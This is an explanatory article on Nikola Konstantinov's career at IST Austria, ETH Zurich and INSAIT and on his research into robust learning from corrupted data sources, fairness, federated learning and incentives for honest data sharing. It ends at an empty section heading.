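# Nikola Konstantinov: career and research in trustworthy machine learning

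## Who is Nikola Konstantinov, and how did he come to lead a research group in Sofia?

Nikola Konstantinov is a Bulgarian researcher in trustworthy machine learning, the study of how to make learned models reliable, fair, private and safe as well as accurate. He leads the machine learning group at INSAIT, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology, which is part of Sofia University. He gives his title there as "tenure-track faculty member", a post that can normally become permanent after a review. His work is mostly mathematical, and he looks for theorems that guarantee how well a learning method will perform under certain conditions.

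His doctoral research dealt with training data from unreliable suppliers. He later studied why anyone would supply good data and how models affect society. He also co-authored COMPL-AI, a 2024 framework that turns requirements of the EU AI Act into tests for language models.

### Education and early research

Konstantinov attended the Sofia High School of Mathematics from 2005 to 2013, then studied at Oxford for a four-year master's degree in Mathematics and Statistics, which he completed in June 2017 according to his page at ETH SRI, a research laboratory at ETH Zurich. His master's thesis, supervised by Dino Sejdinovic, applied kernel dependence measures to unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled data. These measures are statistics that can detect whether two quantities are related even when the relationship is not linear. Oxford's Department of Statistics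 awarded him a prize in 2015, and Jesus College gave him its Davies Prize in 2017 for the most outstanding performance in final examinations.

In September 2017 he began a doctorate at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria) in Klosterneuburg, near Vienna. The biographical note in his doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), lists three "rotations", or short projects in different research groups: multi-task learning with Christoph Lampert, distributed optimisation with Dan Alistarh, and evolutionary game theory with Krishnendu Chatterjee. Konstantinov then joined Lampert's group, but he also wrote two 2018 papers with Alistarh and others on stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a model, in which a computer repeatedly tests the model on a few examples and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. One paper is about several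 processors changing the same parameters without waiting for one another, and the other is about machines that reduce communication by sending only part of each update. Lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can do better than a certain level, became a large part of his own work, and in the thesis he thanks Alistarh for teaching him about them and about optimisation.

Lampert co-wrote all four papers that make up the thesis. Its best-known argument is that learning can succeed even when an adversary controls some of the data sources, provided the data arrive in separate batches. IST Austria nominated the thesis for its best-thesis award in 2022.

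During his doctorate, Konstantinov spent time at Amazon and the University of Milan. In 2019 he was an intern in Amazon's "Intelligent Cloud Control" group, where he developed methods for evaluating and comparing predictive models in cloud computing. He went to Milan through the PhD programme of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning laboratories, which gives each student two supervisors in different countries. He gives the year he joined the programme as 2020 in his thesis, but as 2021 on his INSAIT page and in his interview with ELLIS (2024). His second supervisor was Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi at the University of Milan, whom he visited in 2021, according to a biography in INSAIT's *Dr. Nikola Konstantinov*. They discussed online learning and multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner must choose repeatedly and sees only the outcome of the option it took. The EU-funded project ELISE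 paid for the visit.

After his doctorate, he won a 2022 postdoctoral fellowship at the ETH AI Center in Zurich, where Martin Vechev and Fanny Yang supervised him. There he began working on privacy and on dishonest participants in shared training. The fellowship also connected him to INSAIT through Vechev, who had founded it.

### The institute in Sofia

INSAIT opened on 11 April 2022 under an agreement between Sofia University, the Bulgarian government and Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. Vechev, a professor at ETH Zurich and INSAIT's scientific director, gave this account in an interview with the Bulgarian education newspaper Аз-буки about two years later. Legally, INSAIT is a special unit of Sofia University with its own regulations and governing boards. The Swiss institutes do not own it, but they have influence through several of their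 professors, who sit on its Supervisory Board or Advisory Board, according to SwissCore's *New AI partnership between Switzerland and Bulgaria*. The same source says INSAIT's independent status gives it some freedom over matters such as working conditions. Google, Amazon Web Services and other companies have donated money to INSAIT.

Konstantinov was among the institute's early faculty. INSAIT announced his appointment alongside those of computer vision researchers Wouter Van Gansbeke and Danda Paudel, after its first call for researchers drew over 100 applicants from 22 countries. His task was to build a machine learning group from scratch. The undated announcement describes the institute as "a little over a year" old, which suggests mid-2023. He was in the post by October 2023, when Kristian Minchev started a doctorate under him.

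The institute gained some early recognition that same autumn. According to ELLIS's *Unit Sofia*, the network's Sofia unit, which INSAIT hosts, started on 1 September 2023. Vechev called INSAIT the first organisation from Eastern Europe to join the network. Later that month INSAIT (2023) reported seven accepted papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, where no Bulgarian institution had published before. Konstantinov lists two papers from that year's conference under "At INSAIT" on his publication list, both on the incentives of competitors who train models together. In June 2026 the institute's Bernhard Haeupler won a European Research Council grant of €2.5 million, the first for Bulgaria in natural sciences and engineering, as INSAIT announced in *A Historic Achievement for Bulgaria* (2026).

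Public money pays for much of this, and its use came into dispute in late 2026. On 30 November the Sofia City Prosecutor's Office said it had opened a check on its own initiative after media reports of a lack of transparency at the institute, as the newspaper Сега reported in *Прокуратурата се самосезира за непрозрачност на института ИНСАИТ към СУ* (2026). The check covers the use of state funds, INSAIT's accountability, its work with state bodies and possible links between its research and private companies. By 6 December nobody had announced a finding of wrongdoing, and the institute's leaders had rejected the criticism, according to Fakti.bg's *INSAIT отхвърли критиките за непрозрачност*.

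The sums in the dispute are hard to reconcile. Borislav Petrov, the executive director, said that 166 million leva (about €85 million) was planned over ten years, of which the institute had spent 15 million leva in the first five. In the same television interview, Vechev put the spending at about 15 million euros, nearly twice as much. INSAIT's written reply, in Mediapool's *Колко струва INSAIT и какво получава България* (2026), gives a third figure, €28.56 million, for what the state provided over five years. Money provided and money spent can differ, but that does not explain the gap between Petrov's and Vechev's figures. Mediapool's *Държавата вкарва свой представител в INSAIT* (2026) reported that the government announced on 2 December that the state would have a representative on the Supervisory Board, and that INSAIT is to publish its financial reports. Those reports may settle the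 discrepancy.

### The research group

Konstantinov's INSAIT page names four current students, two of whom have a second supervisor at one of INSAIT's Swiss partner institutes.

Konstantinov supervises Nikita Tsoy jointly with Martin Jaggi of EPFL. Tsoy arrived with degrees in economics and in applied mathematics and physics, and is Konstantinov's most frequent co-author at INSAIT, with four joint papers between 2023 and 2025. Minchev studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford and is interested in learning theory and game theory. Nadia Markova began a doctorate in January 2026 under Konstantinov and David Basin of ETH Zurich, after working on AI systems for regulatory analysis in the Canadian government. Markova studies formal guarantees for machine learning, including in regulation. Kaloyan Tsvetkov joined as a doctoral researcher in October 2025 while finishing a master's degree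 at Sofia University. Tsvetkov works on robust learning and on performative learning, where a published model changes the data that people later use to judge it.

The group's other members have included Kostadin Garov, whom Konstantinov supervised with Vechev, and Ivan Kirev, whom he supervised with Andreas Krause. Both appear in INSAIT's *PhD Students*, a list that seems partly out of date. Kirev has since become a quantitative researcher at the financial data company FactSet, according to INSAIT's *PhDs, Postdocs & Research Scientists*. Undergraduates come for shorter periods, including Lyuben Baltadzhiev of Sofia University, who came to study how models and their training data change each other over time.

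In *Machine Learning*, INSAIT divides the group's work into two lines. The first is strategic behaviour. Many companies, institutions and individuals now contribute to a single model, each with its own interests, and the group studies how to get data owners to contribute and how to keep the result good when some of them try to manipulate the system. The second is the long-term effects of models on society and on future data. Some of the work fits neither line, such as Tsoy and Konstantinov's 2024 paper on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple patterns in the data.

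The most recent honour listed on his page is membership of the ELLIS Society, since April 2023. The programme committees of two leading conferences also chose papers of his for special presentation, one as a long talk at ICML in 2019 and another as a "spotlight" at ICLR in 2023.

### Why Sofia, and what the research is for

In a September 2024 interview with ELLIS, Konstantinov said he was "fascinated by the opportunity to conduct research in my home country", at an institute whose conditions he considered of the highest calibre. He also valued being able to concentrate on his group's research. He suggested that other AI scientists weigh personal as well as professional considerations when choosing where to work, and described Europe as a great place for AI researchers, with a very high standard of living and an openness to progressive ideas.

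Konstantinov also argued for a European network, saying that talent in Europe is plentiful but scattered, so research there can stay competitive only if scientists visit one another and exchange ideas. His own visit to Milan is an example. ELLIS published the interview shortly before applications opened for its PhD programme, and Konstantinov was talking about his employer and a network he belongs to. The interview is therefore good evidence of the reasons he gives for his choice, but much weaker evidence of how Sofia or Europe compares with other places.

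In the interview, Konstantinov said that machine learning theory usually rests on statistical arguments about i.i.d. data, while today's models learn from huge amounts of unreliable data from the internet, crowdsourcing and people's devices. His group wants to narrow this gap between theory and practice.

A spam filter illustrates the gap. Its training data are a list of emails, each labeled "spam" or "not spam". A learning algorithm searches through many possible prediction rules for one that makes few mistakes on this list, but the user cares about emails that have not yet arrived. To connect the two, one assumes that the data are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that all emails, past and future, come from one fixed probability distribution and no email affects another. Under this assumption, the list is a fair sample of future emails, just as a properly drawn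 opinion poll is a fair sample of voters.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, makes this exact. Take one rule that nobody has tuned to the list. The probability that its error rate on *n* i.i.d. examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most

2 · exp(−2*n*ε²).

With 10,000 emails and a margin of two percentage points, the bound is about 0.0007. If an algorithm picks the best of 1,000 rules, the bound is multiplied by 1,000, to about 0.67, which is nearly useless. Under the i.i.d. assumption, more data usually fixes this problem, and doubling the number of emails lowers the bound to about 0.0002.

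Now suppose that a fifth of the emails come from a supplier who has swapped all the labels. A rule that is wrong on only 5% of correctly labelled emails will disagree with 95% of the swapped labels, so its measured error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%. More emails from the same suppliers do not help, because they only make the estimate of this misleading 23% more precise. In the introduction to his thesis, Konstantinov also points out that classic theories of robust learning assume a single block of i.i.d. data with some outliers, whereas data from many suppliers come in batches, some clean and others possibly corrupted.

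The difficulty is greater in federated learning, one of the current topics that Konstantinov lists on his homepage. In federated learning, participants train a shared model while each keeps its own data. For example, suppose several hospitals want a common diagnostic model but are not allowed to pool their patient records. A central server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it a little further on its own records and sends back only the updated parameters. The server averages these, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result for another round.

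The hospitals' patients differ, so the combined data are not identically distributed even if every hospital is honest. The server also cannot open the records to look for mislabelled cases. If the hospitals compete for patients, one may benefit from contributing little, or from sending an update that makes the shared model worse for its rivals.

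## What did his doctoral work show about learning from unreliable data?

Konstantinov's doctoral work starts from a 1993 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. They proved that if an adversary controls a fraction α of the examples in a single dataset, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α/(1−α), however much data there is. If the adversary controls a fifth of the examples, the limit is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

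The adversary is an imaginary worst-case opponent who knows the true distribution, the clean data and the learning algorithm, and who can replace a random share of the examples with anything. In his thesis, Konstantinov concedes that this may look overly pessimistic, but argues that a guarantee against such an opponent also covers careless labelling, faulty instruments and other unforeseen problems.

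The spam filter example shows why this limit exists. Suppose that a quarter of all emails are newsletters, and that either all newsletters are spam or none are. The adversary controls a random fifth of the training list. Correctly labeled newsletters make up a quarter of the remaining four fifths, or 20% of the whole list. The adversary fills its own 20% with newsletters that carry the opposite label. In either case, the list contains equal numbers of newsletters marked "spam" and "not spam", so an algorithm cannot tell from the list which case is true. If it must treat all newsletters alike, it can only guess, and a wrong guess means a 25% error rate on future email. A longer list would not help because the proportions would be the same.

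This rules out PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A hypothesis class is the set of prediction rules from which an algorithm chooses. It is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, an algorithm can use a finite amount of data to find, with probability at least 1−δ, a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. Against Kearns and Li's adversary, no amount of data is enough when ε is small.

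### Data in separate batches

Konstantinov studied what happens when the data come in batches from *N* sources, with *m* examples each. More than half of the sources are clean and share one distribution, while an adversary can rewrite all the data from the rest, which make up a fraction α of the sources. The algorithm can see which source each example came from, but not which sources are clean. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that learning is possible again under these conditions. For yes/no classification, every hypothesis class that is PAC learnable from clean data remains learnable.

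Their method compares sources by their discrepancy, the largest difference in average error that any rule in the hypothesis class shows between two datasets:

disc(*S*₁, *S*₂) = max over all rules *h* of |error of *h* on *S*₁ − error of *h* on *S*₂|.

The earlier spam rule has a 5% error on clean labels and 95% on swapped ones, so the discrepancy between a clean source and a swapped one is at least 0.90. The discrepancy between two clean sources shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. If the discrepancy is small, it hardly matters which of the two datasets one trains on. Other measures of distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are harder to estimate from samples and also count differences that would not affect any rule in the class.

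The algorithm is a filter with four steps:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. For each pair, calculate how large a discrepancy chance alone could plausibly produce if both sources were clean. This is the threshold.
3. Trust a source if its discrepancy is within the threshold for at least half of the other sources.
4. Pool the data of all trusted sources and train on them in the usual way.

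Clean sources pass because they are close to one another and form a majority. A corrupted source can pass only if it is close to at least one clean source, because the corrupted sources are too few to form a majority themselves. Every rule then has nearly the same error on that source's data as on clean data, so the source can do little harm.

With *k* clean sources, the learned rule's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by an amount of order

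1/√(*km*) + α/√*m*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term 1/√(*km*) is the usual rate for learning from all the clean data together, and α/√*m* is the price of the adversary. The filter does not need to know α, and if every source is clean the price disappears.

If two of ten sources are corrupted and each source has 1,000 examples, the formula gives 1/√8,000 + 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.0175. For one clean source alone, the rate is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The limit for a single dataset with a fifth of its examples corrupted is 0.25.

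The figures 0.0175 and 0.032 compare rates and are not actual errors. With the constants restored and 95% confidence, the bound for the ten sources is about 0.31, before adding the terms for the complexity of the hypothesis class. The theorem therefore guarantees very little with this many examples. With 100,000 examples per source, the same calculation gives 0.031, while the single-dataset limit stays at 0.25.

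Konstantinov and colleagues argued from the comparison with a single clean source that honest participants gain by sharing data even if some of the others are malicious. The argument is weaker if the adversary can see all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, because the proven rate then contains the fourth root of α instead of α. In the example, this gives 0.032, which is no better than one clean source. The researchers believe the fourth root is an artefact of their proof.

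They also proved two limits. One applies to algorithms that merge all the data before training, which is a common practice. Because such an algorithm loses track of the sources, an adversary can keep its error above α/(8(1−α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data there is. This is true even though the adversary can alter only certain sources. Robustness therefore depends on knowing which examples came from the same source.

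The other limit is that more sources cannot replace more data per source. However many sources there are, an adversary can in some cases force an error above α/(8*m*), again with a probability of more than 1 in 20. This is plausible because, in the extreme case, a thousand sources with one example each are the same as a single dataset of a thousand examples.

Konstantinov reports in his thesis that Jain and Orlitsky later raised the lower bound from order α/*m* to α/√*m*, which essentially matches the filter's rate, and developed a classification algorithm with similar guarantees. He also reports later work by Hanneke and Kpotufe on sources that have the same best rule but otherwise different distributions. They found that with a fixed amount of data per source, adding sources does not lead to the optimal error even without an adversary, so the assumption that clean sources share one distribution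 is important.

According to the thesis, Konstantinov formulated the problem and proved the guarantee for the filter and the limit on adding sources. Elias Frantar, whom Lampert advised, proved an early version of the result on merging and tested the algorithm. Dan Alistarh helped with proof techniques for the lower bounds and with the comparison to distributed optimisation. Researchers in that field had found similar rates for networks in which some computers misbehave. The thesis leaves out Konstantinov's two 2018 papers with Alistarh, published at the PODC and NeurIPS conferences.

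Konstantinov calls the filter "by and large impractical" for real tasks. Its thresholds come from worst-case bounds and are so loose that corrupted sources usually pass unless each source supplies an enormous number of examples. The theory also ignores how much computation the filter requires.

### A small trusted dataset

*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) had already presented a more practical method, which assumes that the learner has a small dataset known to be clean, such as X-rays labelled by a trusted doctor. With this dataset, the method doesn't need a clean majority, and the sources may have different distributions. However, it assumes a weaker adversary, which can choose the distribution of a source's data but not the individual examples.

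The algorithm gives each source *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. The weights are not negative, add up to 1, and minimise

Σ *w*ᵢ · disc(*S*ᵢ, *T*) + λ · √(Σ *w*ᵢ²/*m*ᵢ),

where *T* is the trusted dataset and *m*ᵢ is the number of examples from source *i*. The discrepancy term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The term with λ favours spreading the weight over many examples, because a rule trained on only a few is unreliable. If λ is zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the trusted data. If λ is very large, the result is ordinary training on everything. The algorithm chooses λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on parts of the trusted data that it held back from training.

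Computing a discrepancy exactly can be hard, so the researchers estimate it with a method from earlier work. They flip the labels of one dataset, merge it with the other and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier does well, some rule fits one dataset and fails on the other, so the discrepancy is large. A source with access to the trusted data can do this itself and report only the estimate, keeping its data private.

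One experiment used Amazon reviews of 957 products. For each product, the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other products. The table shows the mean error on 500 further reviews per product.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Weighting by discrepancy | 28.9% |
| Normalising each source, then merging | 29.8% |
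| Trusted reviews only | 30.1% |
| All reviews merged | 31.2% |
| Median of the sources' predicted probabilities | 32.5% |
| Geometric or component-wise median of the sources' models | 32.9% |
| Robust loss function on merged data | 35.3% |

The standard errors are about 0.2 percentage points, so the lead is probably real, but it is small. The method gets about six more reviews right out of 500 than using the trusted reviews alone. Nobody had tampered with these data. Some products were just less relevant than others, such as USB drives when the task was to classify reviews of books.

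For a test on corrupted data, Konstantinov and Lampert chose Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 yes/no attributes such as "black". They used one group of 500 images as the trusted dataset and 59 other groups of the same size as sources. They corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways: giving every image the same label, shuffling the labels, shuffling the numerical features, blurring the images, turning 30% of the pixels black or white, or swapping the red and blue channels.

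The 85 attributes and six corruptions make 510 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 100 times. They counted a difference as significant if it exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. With 30 of the 59 sources corrupted, their method was significantly better than merging all the data in 370 combinations, and better than using only the trusted data in 487. With 50 corrupted, the counts were 468 and 442. With all 59 corrupted, it tied with using only the trusted data in every combination, the best result one could expect. Across all levels of corruption and all seven baselines, their method was significantly worse only once.

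These results are much stronger than those for the reviews, and they show that the method can work when most sources are bad. But none of the six corruptions was designed to fool this algorithm, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well it would work against a determined adversary.

### Fairness with corrupted data

Konstantinov and Lampert also studied what corrupted data do to fairness. They worked mainly with demographic parity, a definition of group fairness under which a classifier must give positive decisions to the same share of each protected group:

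P(*h*(*X*) = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*h*(*X*) = 1 | *A* = 1).

Here *h*(*X*) = 1 is a positive decision, such as granting a loan, and *A* is the applicant's group. The difference between the two sides measures unfairness. If a bank approves 50% of applications from men and 40% from women, the difference is 0.1.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that an adversary who corrupts a single dataset can in some cases force any algorithm, however much data it has, to choose a rule whose gap is larger than necessary by an amount of order α/*P*₀, where *P*₀ is the smaller group's share of the population. The adversary can do this even while the rule remains as accurate as any in the class. In that case, with a probability of at least one half, the extra gap is at least the smaller of α/(2*P*₀) and 1.

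If the adversary controls 1% of the data, the extra gap is 1 percentage point when the two groups are equally large and 10 points when the smaller group makes up 5% of the population. The extra gap is larger for small groups because demographic parity uses averages within each group. In a dataset of 10,000 people, 100 false records are 1% of the data but equal a fifth of a group of 500. The bias may also go unnoticed for a long time, since the rule is accurate and many systems do not record group membership when they make decisions.

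Some learning problems are easier than the theorem's worst case. If the hypothesis class contains a rule that rejects everyone, for example, an algorithm can always choose that rule, which is perfectly fair but useless. Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that two natural algorithms, given enough data, keep the damage to order α/*P*₀, so the bound cannot be much improved. They concluded that provably fair models may require strict rules for data collection, and suggested checking models against a small trusted dataset.

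Using several sources is another way out. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, built a filter that removes harmful sources before any fairness-aware training begins. Eugenia Iofinova and Konstantinov contributed equally to this paper, which is not part of the thesis. FLEA adds up three measures for each pair of sources:

- the discrepancy, as before;
- the disparity, which is the largest difference in measured unfairness that any rule shows between the two sources;
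- the disbalance, which is the difference in the protected group's share of each source.

FLEA then ranks the sources instead of using fixed thresholds. With five sources, two of them corrupted, it scores each source by the distance to its second-nearest neighbour and keeps the three with the lowest scores. A clean source has two other clean sources nearby, so its score is low. A harmful source has at most one other harmful source near it, so its second-nearest neighbour is clean and far away. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupted and each has enough data, the error and unfairness measured on the remaining data are both close to their true values. The impossibility result does not apply, because it concerns an algorithm that is given only one dataset of unknown quality. However, FLEA discards almost half of the sources even when all are clean.

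Iofinova and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark with 48,841 records, with gender as the protected attribute and two of five sources corrupted. They tried ten kinds of manipulation and clean data, and reported the worst result for each method. Ordinary fairness-aware training fell to an accuracy of 66.2% and a fairness score of 77.6, where 100 means no gap. FLEA reached 70.2% and 97.9, almost the same as training only on the sources known to be clean (70.3% and 98.2). The 2020 filter raised accuracy to 69.3% but left fairness at 77.6, and on three smaller datasets it changed nothing.

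FLEA also relaxes the assumption that all clean sources share one distribution. Each may differ from the target distribution by up to η, the largest difference in the probability of any event, and the guarantee worsens in proportion to η. But the proof requires η to be less than an eighteenth of the smaller group's share of the population, which is about one percentage point for a group that makes up 20%.

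One test used US census data from 51 sources, each with records from a different state, and the clean sources may well have differed by more than this. FLEA still scored 99.4 for fairness with 20 sources corrupted. With 25 corrupted, just under half, it scored 94.2, compared with 99.6 for training on the clean sources alone.

FLEA needs a majority of its data sources to be clean, and its guarantee covers only demographic parity. It also has to train two classifiers for every pair of sources, or about a million classifiers for a thousand sources. Iofinova and colleagues expected that comparing only a random selection of sources could reduce this number, but left the idea to future work.

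The thesis also has a chapter on fair ranking, which uses clean data. Konstantinov and Lampert treated each pair of a search query and an item as a yes/no decision about whether to show the item. This let them apply fairness definitions from classification and penalize unfairness during training. Konstantinov reports that in tests on two ranking datasets, this made the results much fairer, often with little or no loss of quality.

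## What did he study at ETH Zurich, and how did that lead to work on incentives for sharing data?

At ETH Zurich, Konstantinov continued the themes of his thesis. His page at ETH SRI lists robustness and fairness as his focus, along with two papers from the period that he wrote with Martin Vechev. Both are more experimental than his doctoral work. A third project, with Vechev and Florian Dorner, who worked at ETH and at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, was about the motives of those who supply data. This topic became one of his main subjects at INSAIT.

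### Privacy and fairness in Zurich

Federated learning is meant to protect privacy, but researchers had already reconstructed training data from updates based on a single batch of examples. Participants usually train on many batches before they send an update, which makes reconstruction much harder. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, found that the data still leak. In their tests on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, each participant trained ten times on 50 images. They recovered on average more than 45% of a participant's images from realistic updates, compared with less than 10% for an earlier method. Adding random noise to the updates can protect the data but often makes the model less accurate.

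The other paper dealt with individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar cases alike. To apply this principle to a program that flags toxic comments, researchers have to decide which changes to a comment should leave the program's decision unchanged. Earlier methods mostly swapped words from fixed lists, which easily leads to mistakes. For example, "white house" becomes "black house", and replacing "old" with "gay" in a complaint about a film turns a harmless comment into an insult.

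In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) used language models, including GPT-3, to rewrite comments so that they mentioned a different demographic group. They then asked crowdworkers whether the two versions deserved the same treatment, and the workers said yes for more than 75% of the pairs. The researchers used these answers to train a model to predict human judgement on the remaining pairs, then trained a fairer toxicity classifier using the pairs predicted to deserve the same treatment. The judgements apply only to toxicity, because similarity depends on the task. For example, two biographies that differ only in gender may count as similar in a job application but not on a dating site.

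### From adversaries to competitors

The adversary in Konstantinov's thesis does as much damage as possible. A company that trains a model together with its competitors instead wants a good model for itself and, ideally, worse ones for its rivals. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) asked how such companies would behave and how to make honesty their best choice.

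In the simplest version of their game, *N* firms want to estimate the same unknown average. Each has *n* observations and should send the mean of its own data to a server, which averages the messages and returns the result. A firm can instead add random noise or a fixed shift to its message. When the result comes back, it can subtract its own distortion, and if it distrusts the others it can give extra weight to its own data. Its reward is

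(average squared error of the other firms) − λ · (its own squared error),

where a larger λ means that the firm cares more about its own accuracy.

Suppose five delivery companies want to know the average delivery time in a city, and each company's own estimate has a squared error of 1, so it is typically wrong by about a minute. If all five share their estimates honestly, the average has a squared error of only 0.2. If one company adds random noise of about five minutes to its message, the shared average moves by a fifth of that, or one minute. The rivals' squared error then rises by 1, to 1.2, which is worse than if they had used their own estimates. The dishonest company can subtract its own noise and keep its error of 0.2, so its reward rises by 1.

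The rivals can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but even the best mix leaves them with an error of about 0.64. As long as they give the shared average any weight, more noise does more harm. Dorner and colleagues proved that the game therefore has no Nash equilibrium with finite distortions, meaning that whatever finite distortions the firms choose, at least one firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. If shifts are ruled out and there is a limit to how much noise a firm can plausibly add, every firm adds the maximum.

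Their solution is a payment rule. Each firm pays a penalty of *C* times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and the server divides each firm's penalty equally among the others. A firm's net payment is therefore

*C* · (its squared distance) − *C* · (average squared distance of the other firms).

In the example, the noise moves the dishonest company's message about four minutes further from the average, which adds 16 to its squared distance. It also moves the average about a minute away from the honest messages, which adds 1 to each of their squared distances. The dishonest company's expected net payment therefore rises by 15*C*. With *C* = 0.1, it pays 1.5 more to gain 1, so it does better by being honest. Changing the amount of noise would not alter this, because the gain and the payment both grow with the square of the noise.

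With five firms, any *C* above 1/15 is enough, and in general *C* must exceed 1/((*N*−1)² − 1). If everyone is honest, the payments cancel out on average. The theorem also guarantees that joining is better than working alone if the others are honest and λ is above *N*/(*N*−1)², or about 0.31 here. The server can calculate the payments from the messages alone, without knowing the true average or who has cheated.

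When firms are honest, the error keeps falling as more of them join. This is impossible when a fixed share of participants are worst-case adversaries, so assuming that participants are self-interested competitors instead gives a much stronger guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover a saboteur who doesn't care about money.

Where payments are impossible, the server can send a noisier result to firms whose messages look suspicious. The original theorem about this version contained a mistake, which the researchers found while using a large language model to formalise their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A firm could avoid harm from the noise by ignoring the server's result, and then distort its own message without limit. The corrected theorem covers only firms that give the shared estimate some minimum weight, although a larger *C* can make this minimum as small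 as one likes. The payment rule does not need this assumption.

The researchers extended the payments to stochastic gradient descent under stronger assumptions. The loss function must be strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and firms may only add noise, in amounts they must choose in advance. Large enough payments then keep the noise below any chosen level.

Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions, so the researchers ran experiments with them on handwritten characters and tweets. When the penalty was high enough, participants did best by adding almost no noise. On the handwriting data, heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. With the penalty set higher than needed to deter that noise, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 on average. But there is no formula for choosing *C* when the conditions are not met.

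The method also requires firms to value money and model quality on a common scale. A large group could collude to move the average towards its own false messages. Honest participants with unusual data might pay a lot or stay away. For these reasons, Dorner and colleagues recommended the method only for firms, not individuals.

Konstantinov listed INSAIT as his affiliation on the paper, while Dorner and Vechev listed ETH, where he has also worked. The fourth author, Georgi Pashaliev, was at the Sofia High School of Mathematics, which Konstantinov had attended.

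### When competitors gain from sharing

Firms' honesty in sharing data matters only if they are willing to share it at all. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) studied when competing firms would be willing, using a standard economic model of competition, in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*. Their running example is a city with a few taxi companies, which use trip data to schedule drivers and cut costs. If two of them pool their data, both become more efficient, but each also faces a stronger competitor.

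They assumed that a company with *n* records has a cost per kilometre of

*c*(*n*) = *a* + *b*/*n*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfect model and β, between 0 and 1, is lower for harder learning tasks. A second parameter, γ, measures how similar the companies' services are. It is 0 if they do not compete and close to 1 if customers hardly care which one they use. When companies compete by choosing how much to supply, company 1 gains from full sharing if

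(2−γ) · (*c*₁ − *c*ₛ) > γ · (*c*₂ − *c*₁),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two companies' costs without sharing and *c*ₛ is their common cost with the pooled data. The left side reflects company 1's own saving, and the right side the cost advantage that it gives up.

Suppose company 1 has records of 3,000 trips and company 2 has 1,000. The smaller company always gains from sharing. The larger one gains only if the two compete loosely enough, with γ below 0.22 for an easy task (β = 1) or below 0.31 for a harder one (β = 0.5). The limit is higher for the harder task because additional data remain useful for longer. If the companies compete by setting prices, which is fiercer competition in this model, both limits are slightly lower.

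Companies can also share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov modelled the negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two companies' gains. In the example with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the larger company would refuse full sharing. Under the bargaining solution, the smaller company shares all 1,000 of its records and receives about 215 of the larger one's 3,000. The figure of 215 is an approximation for cases where data affect only a small part of the cost.

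With more than two companies, there are many more possible alliances, so they used simulations. Companies again formed larger data-sharing groups when the task was harder and when their products were less similar.

Tsoy and Konstantinov described their contribution as mostly conceptual. They left out legal restrictions, training costs and damage to reputation, and assumed that companies know how much data their competitors have and that all data come from the same distribution. In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024), Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues criticised the model's dependence on a particular market structure and instead studied hidden differences in data quality. They measured quality with a discrepancy like the one Konstantinov and Lampert had used in 2019.

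If participants simply declare the quality of their own data, those with good data may leave because the others' data make the shared model worse. Their departure lowers the average quality, so more participants leave. In the model of Capitaine and colleagues, this continues until nobody remains, or only the participant with the worst data. Payments can prevent this, and a statistical check of the declared quality can prevent it with high probability.

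Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau answered Tsoy and Konstantinov more directly in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026). They studied firms that compete on the quality of their models, as search engines do, rather than on price or quantity. In their model, some partial sharing contract always leaves every firm better off. They recommend one under which the firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and the others receive just enough to improve by the same percentage as that firm. For example, if the largest firm's probability of making a sale to a visitor rises from 60% to 66%, a rival at 50% receives enough data to reach 55%. Their relative market shares stay the same, and neither firm gains by declaring less data than it has.

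In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, Colin-Mourre and colleagues again found that sharing helps more when the task is harder. It also helps more when the firms start with similar amounts of data. However, the contract assumes that firms with equal amounts of data will have equally good models, and it requires a trusted body to hold and distribute the data.

### When privacy has a price

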